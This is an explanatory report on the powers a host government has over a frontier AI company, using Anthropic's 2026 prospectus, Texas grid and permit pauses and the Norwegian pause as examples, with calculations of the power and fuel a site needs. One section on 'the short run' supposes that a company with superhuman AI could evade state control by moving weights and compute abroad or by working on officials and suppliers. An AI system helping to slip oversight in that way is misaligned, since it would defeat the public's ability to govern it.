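# The physical and legal powers a government holds over an AI company on its soil

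## What a government can reach when an AI company is on its soil

Every government has powers over the companies on its territory, because it grants building permits, regulates the electricity grid, controls the border, licenses exports, supervises banks and runs the courts and the police. These powers affect frontier developers more than most companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best available level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or DeepSeek in China. Many software companies need little more than offices, laptops and some rented servers. A frontier developer needs compute, the capacity of a very large number of specialised chips, and those chips require buildings, cooling water and a great deal of electricity. Its host government is the state where the company, its staff and most of its machines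 are located, and whose laws apply to them. A chokepoint is something the company cannot do without and the state can withhold or take.

Until recently, the question of how far these powers go was confined to AI safety circles and classified policy discussions, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* It became a practical question in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department called the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two strongest models. The government did all this without taking ownership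 of anything. The Cairo Review's analysis places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum that begins with reporting duties and runs through compute licensing and priority access, and a government can exert a lot of control before the question of ownership comes up.

### The company as a physical and legal object

Anthropic is the best-documented example because it published a prospectus (form S-1) in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. Almost everything it computes on belongs to other companies. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its main cloud suppliers, and it rents Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's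 SpaceX. Under a newer arrangement, Anthropic Direct, partner firms secure the land, power and building and then manage the site, while Anthropic leases the compute inside, as Forlini explained in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Some of the chips may belong to a company created to buy them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a vendor's reconstruction from press reports, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which such a company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and elsewhere.

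A government can deprive Anthropic of compute by sending an order to a landlord, a cloud provider, a chip lessor or the operator of a gas plant instead of to Anthropic. Each has its own licences to protect, but would also lose a very large customer by complying.

A second layer is chips on order. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, in a later draft of the prospectus. Totals in the press differ because some leave out leases and others include estimates. These chips are mostly made outside the host government's territory. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as a significant vulnerability.

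The company's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They take up almost no room, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. The weights have to be on the machines that run the model, so copies sit in buildings that Anthropic's suppliers own.

A government can also reach the company's staff and money. Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, and $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Many of the staff are not American, and the money is largely entries in accounts at regulated financial firms.

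The last thing a government can reach is the company's charter. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of financially disinterested trustees generally chooses the majority of the board, while a single share held jointly by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Four founders can decide how that share votes on ordinary issues. A government that wanted to change the company's decisions would therefore have only a few people to pressure.

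### Four measures

Powers as different as a building permit and an arrest warrant need a common scale, and four measures give one.

*Delay before effect* is the time between the government's order and the point when it impairs the company's work. For a disconnected machine it is close to zero. For new chips it can be long. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if a ban covered only new purchases, earlier ones would keep arriving for a year or more. The company can run short of money before it runs short of machines. According to a comment that Willison (2026) posted on his blog in June, developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up, so every week a release is held up takes away part of that period.

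*Replacement time* is the time the company would need to get what was withheld another way. Anthropic's one real defence is its own software layer, which spreads work over four families of chips at several cloud providers and so makes it less dependent on any one of them. But it has no spare compute to move work onto, since by its own account customers want more than it has. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account that draws on Politico, reports that Anthropic also warned that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large facility. The contract with SpaceX's AI arm shows how the delay and the replacement time can differ. From early 2027 either side may end it on 90 days' notice, whereas capacity ordered in the normal way takes a year or more to arrive. Anthropic can buy compute at short notice for a higher price, which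 would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. A power is strong where the delay is short and the replacement time long, and most of the comparison between powers depends on these two numbers.

An official will sign an order more readily if he can withdraw it in two weeks, and a company will be more inclined to comply and wait. The Commerce Department, for example, lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models before the end of that month. But withdrawing an order may not bring back researchers who have emigrated, and it cannot recover a copy of the weights that is already in foreign hands.

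The fourth measure is the *number of people who must cooperate*. Freezing accounts requires a handful of banks. Taking over and running a data center would require engineers who know the system, many of them employees of the company under attack. Each extra person could refuse, stall, or act on their own interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, customers and rivals of Anthropic, so it is hard to predict how readily any of them would carry out an order against it.

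### Slowing growth and stopping work

A government can limit an AI company's growth by refusing permits, new grid connections or new chips, but the company's existing machines keep running. It can disrupt work already under way by disconnecting the company from the grid, arresting its executives or freezing its accounts. One department can do both, even under one statute. For example, it can slow hiring by charging a high fee for new work visas, or remove a researcher from a project by cancelling a visa. Rahman reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (2026) that Anthropic listed "targeted immigration or visa actions" among the risks to its business, alongside investigations and licensing restrictions.

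A government can slow an AI company's growth by regulating its access to electricity. On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US interstate electricity, ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Stricter rules would matter a good deal to a company with $321.4 billion of leases that start between 2026 and 2028, but they would not affect a model already in training.

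Slowing an ordinary AI company's growth would usually be enough to restrain it, since a developer that stops adding compute falls behind those that keep adding it. Anthropic is a less ordinary case. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and thezvi reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI. If that worked well enough on a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress without new hardware. A government could not prevent that by refusing a permit and would have to use its powers to stop work.

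Many powers of both kinds rest on three US legal instruments. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign interest when he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president give defence orders priority and direct industrial supply.

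Even when a statute exists, it can be unclear what it lets the government do. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to change its terms of service, but jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that it remains unclear how the act could have applied.

### Many hands on the levers

"The government" is shorthand for many separate bodies. In the United States, a federal commission sets rules for the interstate grid, state and local authorities decide most questions of land and building, several federal departments control exports, visas and bank sanctions, and judges can halt what any of these bodies does. Data centers in Texas and New York come under different governors, and either governor may want the jobs from a project that a federal department wants to delay, or may want to delay a project that the department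 supports.

In the dispute with Anthropic, parts of the US government acted against one another. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The executive branch was also divided. In early June the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, was reportedly using Anthropic's strongest model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Later that month Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington to argue against the export order, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a key role in the talks, according to Investor.bg's *Спирането на модела на Anthropic бележи обрат в САЩ*,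 which relays a Bloomberg report. During the same days the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Not long before, the president had signed an order that expressly disclaimed any licensing regime for AI models.

The Cairo Review describes the June decision as improvised by cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials, with no settled answer about who had authority. A company can therefore play one office off against another, and it can win in court, but settling a dispute with one department does not settle it with the rest of the government.

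China has more ways to control an AI company, including cybersecurity reviews, model registration, compute allocation and informal administrative guidance, so it has less need to formally seize one. Chinese officials also have reason to avoid a heavy-handed takeover, because a laboratory that lost its best researchers as a result would fall behind.

### Why the company cannot simply leave

After the June order, CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) urged American AI firms to move their legal domicile and operations to a country willing to promise non-interference in return for infrastructure investment and taxes. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues against the idea in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), starting with the point that moving the headquarters achieves little. A company that relocates to Europe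 but keeps renting American data centers is still within the US government's reach, so real independence means moving chips, money, intellectual property and staff.

Chips are the hardest of the four to move abroad. Taking controlled hardware out of the country counts as an export under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even without a sale, so the president can forbid it. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions out of data centers whose locations the government knows. Buying replacements abroad would not solve the problem, because Washington can threaten to cut off American equipment and software to chip manufacturers that supply the company.

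Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president could block a departing company's transactions with foreigners, which a departure would almost certainly involve. The company would lose its American accounts and investors. Any international bank that wants to do business in the United States would also have to refuse it, so it is unclear how the company would pay salaries. A court had recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research thinks that ruling would be of little help to a departing company, because tariffs are taxes and an asset freeze is an outright restriction. Anthropic also has contracts, which Redwood's essay does not discuss, that require it to pay Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel them only if Google or Amazon breaches the agreement.

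Intellectual property looks easier to move, since weights are only data. Redwood Research argues that the transfer would be illegal, that the company's leaders would face arrest, and that the transfer would probably be detectable because a highly capable model would appear abroad without the usual training runs. This is the weakest of the four steps. Detection after the fact deters only people the police can still reach, and the scope of export law over weights and model access is in dispute. But weights are of limited use without compute, so this step depends on the argument about chips. Redwood Research concedes that individual staff could leave with their own savings. Their knowledge would probably not be enough to compete with the companies they left, and hundreds of people could not leave in secret.

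All this depends on the government wanting to stop the move. Redwood Research expects that it would, comparing the shock to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada and pointing to support in both parties for keeping the American lead in AI. It also notes that Washington has been willing to coerce allies, for instance with secondary sanctions over Iran. The current administration's fairly relaxed approach to selling chips abroad is evidence against this view. Redwood Research replies that chip sales benefit American firms and that officials can tighten the rules later, whereas they could hardly compel a departed company to come back.

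That seems right for a sudden departure but less convincing for a slow one, in which companies build new data centers overseas contract by contract and American suppliers profit from each. A speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview says developers might want this for several reasons, including less exposure to one country's politics, but that it is practical only if building abroad is not much slower. Redwood Research believes a gradual exit would also provoke a backlash, but it found no good estimates of where each company's compute is. It also thinks blocking an exit is considerably easier than nationalising a company, partly because the sections of the Defense Production Act that allowed expropriation have expired.

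According to the essay, a company that abandoned its American assets would lose its competitive position "unless it is already extremely far ahead of all other companies".

### The short run

A company with superhuman AI might be in that position. Superhuman AI here means AI that surpasses the best human experts at research, strategy, persuasion and computer security. Given enough years, such a company might build its own power plants and chip factories, or move to a country that depends on it. The short run is the period before that, when the company has superhuman AI but still relies on outside power, chips, money and people.

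During that period, the company might escape some of its host government's powers by finding a substitute before an order takes effect, by getting its weights and enough compute out of the country, or by ensuring that the officials, judges and suppliers who would have to act do not. Superior intelligence helps much more with some of these than others. It may do a great deal to change an official's mind, but it does much less to shorten the time a factory needs to deliver a transformer.

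## Electricity supply and grid connection

Developers now plan single data centers that will draw more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, over 1% of the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. No utility can take on a customer of that size without new lines and substations, so the company must apply for a connection years ahead, and several public bodies can refuse it. Once the site is running, the authorities could physically stop it by cutting its power, but the law treats disconnection very differently from refusing a connection.

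Texas is a good example of the procedure, partly because some of Anthropic's leased sites are reportedly there and partly because Texas officials argued publicly about it for much of 2026. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose members the governor appoints, supervises ERCOT. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has little authority over this grid because it lies almost wholly within Texas.

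### From request to power

A developer starts by asking the local utility for a connection. Since 2025, Texas Senate Bill 6 has set the terms for new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts (MW). The developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial screening study, show that it owns or leases the land, and tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to drop this one. A utility owned by a city or a cooperative can add its own conditions, which the commission may not limit.

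ERCOT then studies what the new demand would do to the grid. It now studies many large requests together, and calls the first group Batch Zero. Each developer submits a dynamic model, technical data on how its site will behave when voltage or frequency changes. By August 2026 ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18% acceptable at first reading. A developer with a deficient model loses its place in the batch if it doesn't fix the model within 24 days. According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), a "studied load" may get all the power it asked for, get part of it, or have to wait for a later batch. Projects that are further along count as "base load", and the study takes their demand as given. ERCOT makes these decisions, and the commission rules on exceptions.

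Developers must also post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to enter Batch Zero, according to Soos (2026), *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*. For a 1,200 MW site, that is $60 million. The utility has to confirm to ERCOT that the money is in place. Under Senate Bill 6, the developer gets it back in stages as the site reaches its promised consumption.

During construction, the utility builds the lines and the developer pays for most of them. To count as base load, many projects must also attest that they have ordered any equipment that takes 18 months or longer to arrive, signed contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor, and obtained their site approvals. They must also confirm who will use the electricity, which allows ERCOT to identify an AI company that rents its data center when the landlord files the application.

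Once the building is finished, a site must complete two more steps before it can receive power. It must first go through one of ERCOT's quarterly assessments, which check whether the grid will stay stable with the new sites on it. ERCOT's *Large Load Prerequisites for the Quarterly Stability Assessment* (2026) set 1 August 2026 as the deadline for sites that wanted power early in 2027, and a developer that misses such a deadline waits for the next quarter. ERCOT must then give its approval to energise, meaning to switch the power on.

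### The Texas pause of August 2026

On 3 August, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, stopped this process with a two-page letter to the commission and ERCOT (Abbott 2026). He told them to verify and audit every data center in the connection process before letting any more advance, and to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. He pointed to about 474 GW of requests, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and said data centers made up about 90% of them. He also complained that some data centers had not answered a state survey on their water and power use.

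ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), issued at 3:22 that afternoon, announced that ERCOT would miss its 7 August deadline for sorting the requests. ERCOT also stopped approving the energisation of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The governor needed very few people to cooperate, and they did so within hours.

The pause affected companies at very different speeds. Seventeen large sites had finished every step except the approval to energise, and their demand would have reached 6,608 MW over five years. The pause affected their owners immediately, because they had paid for buildings they could not switch on. Projects still in the study phase lost some months in a process that would have run well into 2027 anyway. Sites between 25 and 75 MW could still connect, so a developer willing to split its work across smaller sites could partly avoid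 the pause. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects in this size range, totalling 8,766 MW. However, training one large model across many small sites is harder than training it in one place, and the operators of these sites had their own questionnaires to answer.

Much of the 474 GW was never going to be built. ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests in September. According to the National Law Review, it classed 204 projects (66.4 GW) as base load and 158 (127.9 GW) as studied load, and left 373 (302.2 GW) out of Batch Zero. These total about 497 GW, and ERCOT (2026) had already counted nearly 500 GW on 28 July, so Abbott was probably using an older total. Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chairman, had said in June that much of the load "will not actually come here." Still, the base load alone equals almost three quarters of the state's record peak of a little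 over 90 GW, and its developers have land, contracts and deposits.

In the first days of the Texas data center pause, the energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). It also estimated that 20% of the American data center pipeline was at risk (Walton 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). These forecasts were made when nobody knew how long the delay would last, and they include projects that might have slipped for other reasons. The count of 17 finished sites is a firmer measure of the immediate harm.

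A pause can keep delaying sites after the order behind it is lifted, unless someone also adjusts the deadlines that depend on it. A site needed its final classification to enter the quarterly stability assessment, and ERCOT had postponed all final classifications. Without an exception, this would have delayed six sites with about 1,959 MW due to start in early 2027, and up to 17 sites with 6,874 MW due the following quarter, regardless of the audit's findings. ERCOT asked for permission to assess them provisionally, and the commission agreed on 20 August, according to ERCOT's *PUC Approval of Good Cause Exceptions Relating To Batch Zero Process* (2026).

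By early December the pause was four months old. The governor's separate halt on environmental permits had ended on 16 November, which led to reports that Texas had lifted its freeze, but the National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT was due to file two reports by 10 December, one on which projects qualify for Batch Zero and one on their effects on local communities, and the commission was to discuss them on 17 December. By 3 December, 95% of the audited projects had answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Even if the audit finds no problems, grid connections might not resume for long. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January. She promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas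 data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Besides causing delay, the audit gave the state information about the projects. It included more than 250 questions, covering tax breaks, water, generators and, at Abbott's request, who owns and controls each project. A large project that does not answer loses its place in Batch Zero. By making answers a condition of electricity, a government could learn most of what it wanted to know about where the compute in its territory was going and who was behind it.

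If Texas used this power to openly refuse a developer because officials disliked its tenant, the decision would be hard to defend. The criteria are general, and a developer that ERCOT excludes can go to dispute resolution, as ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) explains. Exceptions to the criteria give officials more discretion. In July ERCOT received 41 requests from developers that had missed some requirement, and it planned to consider 11 of them. An official who wanted to hold up one company could leave its request off that list, and the company would have trouble proving why. The pause applied to everyone, which made it easier for the state to defend in court but poorly suited to disciplining a particular company.

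### Norway, and the attempt to speed things up elsewhere

On 9 November 2026, Norway's national grid operator, Statnett, stopped granting new grid reservations to data centers until at least August 2027, according to Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom*. Data centers had asked for about 34 GW, while Norway's peak demand is about 25 GW. Of the requested capacity, 0.8 GW was connected, 4.2 GW had reservations, 10.8 GW was in the queue and 18 GW was at the inquiry stage. Projects with reservations keep their place but still need approval before they connect, and the pause does not affect sites that are already running.

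Statnett is using the time to write technical requirements, including how fast a data center may change its consumption and when it must stay connected during a disturbance. On the same day, the government announced a licensing scheme that will keep out new cryptocurrency mines. Existing mines cannot get more capacity and may face restrictions later, so the Norwegian state is willing to rank customers by what they use electricity for. The law firm CMS reports that the ministry decided against a compensation scheme for customers whom officials pass over under a new section of the Energy Act, and expects to pay only where the constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights requires it.

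Federal regulators in the United States are pushing for faster grid connections. On 16 November PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, responded to June orders from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) by proposing to study new data centers and new power plants together in a single 12-month process. PJM says this "should be twice as fast as the current process" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). It has reason to hurry because it expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that. But it does not expect to open the first application window until late November 2027, so even if FERC approves everything, the first projects would finish their studies around the end of 2028. *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup, 2026) describes the resulting rules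 as more fractured than before.

Faster connection comes with the condition that the grid operator can interrupt or reduce a customer's supply. One of PJM's proposed services is "non-firm", meaning that PJM could interrupt it when the grid is short of power. ERCOT offers a similar path to large customers that agree to be curtailed, or ordered to cut their consumption for a time, when local lines are overloaded. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to accept such terms, but would give up part of its protection against being cut off later.

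### Cutting off a running site

Senate Bill 6 contains two compulsory curtailment rules, both of which apply only in a shortage. One covers large sites whose backup generators can supply at least half of their demand. ERCOT may warn these customers when conditions reach a threshold it sets, which can be before or during an energy emergency. Once it has used all its available market services except those that keep the grid's frequency steady, it may direct the utility to make the customer either start its generators or reduce its load. The rule does not override emission limits, so a site whose permit does not allow its generators to run any longer would have to cut consumption.

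The other rule concerns firm load shed, the stage at which a grid operator cuts off customers because supply cannot meet demand. Utilities must have a protocol for curtailing each customer they serve at transmission voltage, the high voltage that very large sites use, and must install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. They have to consult the customer only "to the extent feasible." The rule covers sites that connected after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* reads it as covering every other new transmission-voltage customer, which would include nearly any new AI data center. Senate Bill 6 also sets up a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large users to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

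Both compulsory rules tie cuts to the condition of the grid, so neither permits a cut as punishment for a customer's conduct. If ERCOT had ample supply, Senate Bill 6 would give the governor no ground for cutting power to an AI company's site. In a real emergency he might have slightly more scope, because the statute does not fix the order in which large customers are cut off, and someone could put the disfavoured site first. Its power would return when the emergency ended. A company that suspected retaliation could also go to court, where Anthropic won a First Amendment ruling against the federal government in August.

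But the law requires the equipment, which works whatever the reason for using it. A utility that can curtail one site during a winter storm can do the same in mild weather, if its staff follow the instruction. Utilities also disconnect customers for unpaid bills, so freezing a company's money could eventually lead a utility to cut off its power.

The federal government's main tool is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. When the secretary of energy finds an emergency because of a sudden rise in demand, or a shortage of electricity or of the facilities to produce or carry it, he may order whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission he judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. This power covers the Texas grid, which is exempt from most federal electricity regulation. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked for help on 24 January 2026 as Winter Storm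 Fern threatened the state, and the secretary signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* at 7:34 that evening, Washington time.

The order let ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort, when it was about to cut off customers or was already doing so. It exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, water treatment plants and similar facilities, and it expired at the end of 27 January. The department amended the order the day after issuing it to let the generators exceed federal environmental permit limits, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). In May the department gave PJM the same authority during a heatwave, according to Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026).

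These orders move a data center from the grid to its own generators, so its computers can keep running for as long as the fuel lasts. To use section 202(c) against one firm, the secretary would have to find a shortage and then explain why denying power to that firm was the best way to meet it. The January order's finding of an emergency also cites unspecified "other causes", and a secretary might try to rest a case on those words, though the case looks weak. However, he can sign an order in an evening and a judge may need days to suspend it, and a few days without power would do real damage to a company in the middle of a training run.

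Grid operators also have a technical reason to hesitate before cutting off a very large site. Suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand would upset the balance between supply and demand across the whole grid, which is the kind of event Statnett's new requirements are meant to prevent. Engineers would want to reduce the site's power in steps, which would give the company some warning.

### A one-gigawatt site without the grid

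A site with 1 GW of computing load and another 20% for cooling, conversion losses and other overhead draws 1.2 GW, or 28.8 gigawatt-hours a day. The figures that follow assume typical values for such equipment and do not describe any particular site.

If the utility disconnects a 1.2-gigawatt data center without warning, batteries take over at once. Batteries sized for five minutes at full load would hold 100 megawatt-hours. That is long enough to start generators, or to save the state of a training run and shut down cleanly. Running the whole site on diesel would take 400 generators of 3 MW each, not counting spares. At 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon, they would burn about 2 million gallons (nearly 8 million litres) a day. A 48-hour supply would be about 4 million gallons. After that, the site would need about 230 tanker trucks a day, or one every six minutes, and they would have to use public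 roads that the police can close.

A site built mainly for training may well have generators for only part of its load, because an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved state. Cutting grid power to such a site takes effect within a few minutes, compared with about two days for a site with full diesel backup. Replacing the grid supply takes much longer in either case, since a new grid connection takes years and a new power plant needs equipment that the company must order far ahead.

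A company that doesn't want to depend on the grid can build its own gas plant from the start. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, observes that the Texas projects getting built tend to have their own power and a committed customer, and mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without a grid link. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, so the August pause did not stop them. A developer that wants to attach its data center to an existing power plant usually needs approval under Senate Bill 6. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. The commission can require the data center to reduce its load during certain events, but if it misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead.

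On-site generation needs a steady supply of gas. An efficient combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbines' waste heat to make more electricity, burns about 7,000 British thermal units (Btu) for each kilowatt-hour. A cubic foot of gas holds about 1,037 Btu. The daily need is therefore

28.8 million kWh × 7,000 Btu per kWh ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot ≈ 194 million cubic feet.

Simple turbines, which a developer can usually install sooner, burn about 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour and would need roughly 278 million cubic feet of gas a day. Trucks cannot deliver this much gas for long, and storing it is difficult. A tank holding the liquefied equivalent of a billion cubic feet would supply the efficient plant for about five days and the simple turbines for less than four. It would also be a major construction project that needed its own approvals.

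A site that runs its own gas turbines depends on a pipeline company instead of ERCOT and the utility, and the pipeline company can cut off gas about as easily as a utility can cut off power. In Texas, the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas despite its name, oversees pipelines within the state, and FERC regulates the rates and service of those that cross state lines. Either regulator would need a legal ground to stop deliveries to one customer, much as ERCOT would. The turbines also need a state air permit, which applies to one named site, and an inspector can enforce its conditions against that site alone.

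## Land, building and environmental permits

A data center needs several approvals, including an air permit, from different offices. The table lists the main ones in the United States, with Texas rules where they differ or set a deadline. The times are typical and assume that nobody objects.

| Approval | Who grants it | Usual time | If the builder goes ahead without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county council (most Texas counties have no zoning power) | Several months, with public hearings | Stop-work order, daily fines, sometimes a court order to remove the building |
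| Building permit | City or county building department | Weeks to months; Texas cities must generally act within 45 days | Stop-work order; the city can refuse to let anyone occupy the building |
| Water supply and discharge | City utility, groundwater district or state regulator | Weeks or months for a city connection, often over a year for a new right to river water | The supplier refuses to connect the site; fines |
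| Stormwater runoff, for building sites of an acre or more | State regulator | Almost immediate where approval is automatic | Earthworks must stop; fines |
| Air, for gas turbines and diesel generators | State regulator, sometimes a county health department | Weeks for small standard units, a year or more for a large power plant | Daily penalties; a court can order the plant to stop |

Objections can greatly lengthen these times. Opponents of a gas export terminal in Port Arthur, Texas, delayed its air permit for nearly four years, though the company eventually won, according to Mondaq's *A Fifth Circuit Case On BACT Reflects Trend In Citizen Opposition* (2025).

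### The Texas environmental pause

On 21 September 2026 Governor Abbott, who had already paused grid connections, told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to "halt all permits sought by data centers" until ERCOT finished its review. He set no minimum size and made no exception for sites that generate their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory, according to National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* (2026). The order therefore reached many developers the grid pause had missed. About half of the planned Texas capacity is due to have its own generation, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Those projects need air permits in addition to the stormwater approval required for every large site.

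Abbott ordered the pause by letter, without a new law. Texas statute still requires TCEQ to grant "within a reasonable time" an air permit that meets the requirements, so a developer with a complete application could have argued that the agency was acting unlawfully. The pause lasted eight weeks, probably too short for such a case to get far.

TCEQ had trouble carrying out the order. FracTracker, which monitors the oil and gas industry, and the consumer group Public Citizen searched the agency's records and found 35 permitting actions for data center projects after the governor's letter. According to Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026), staff had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three. The governor's press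 secretary replied that the pause covered approvals, not the processing of applications. That distinction would explain most of the actions but not the stormwater approvals.

Those approvals were automatic. The system grants approval when a developer files a notice online, so no official had to make a decision or could refuse. On 21 October TCEQ shut down the whole filing system, which companies of all kinds use for air and water permits, and asked for paper applications so that staff could identify the data centers. High Plains Public Radio's *Texas environmental agency shuts down online permit filing system* (2026) quotes a FracTracker researcher, Sam Law, who saw this as a sign that the regulator could not tell which permits belonged to data centers.

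TCEQ also suspended at least 17 approvals it had already granted. Law estimated that they covered 5.2 square miles where developers had been free to clear and dig, according to Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026). He argued that work on those sites had to stop at once, but he thought it might have continued and asked the agency to inspect. A regulator can therefore suspend a permit for a site under construction within days, but it still has to send someone to check that work has stopped.

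TCEQ had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, after the governor's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information, though ERCOT had not yet published any findings. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium from 19 January that would last until the legislature acts. The legislative session ends on 31 May. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* notes that Republicans still hold the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so she would need a deal with them to get the new laws she wants. She has not settled how wide the pause will be. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that a SpaceX investor pointed to an interview in which she said it would spare projects that already have permits. That exemption would matter a great deal, because the article also cites a Modo Energy estimate that 25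 GW of Texas projects are under construction and only another 4.6 GW have permits but no construction yet.

### How much pauses delay

Rystad Energy, a Norwegian research firm, expects the United States to add 121 GW of data center capacity from 2027 to 2030. In its base case, Hinojosa's pause runs until new rules take effect in September 2027 and delays about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the total. If agencies then need six to eight months to clear the backlog instead of two, the delayed capacity grows to about 7 GW, and if the pauses last another year, it passes 10 GW. Without a new Texas pause, the firm expects delays to about 1 GW nationwide. It counts a site as delayed if it starts at least three months late, and it assumes that developers still build all of these sites.

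The numbers are low because the pauses do not affect most of the capacity. Only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built still needs approval, and developers have already started or roofed about half of what they plan for 2027 and 2028. Ordinary construction delays push back nearly a third of the capacity expected in those two years, far more than the pauses do. Some developers may also file for stormwater approval early, before 19 January, so that they can clear land during a pause.

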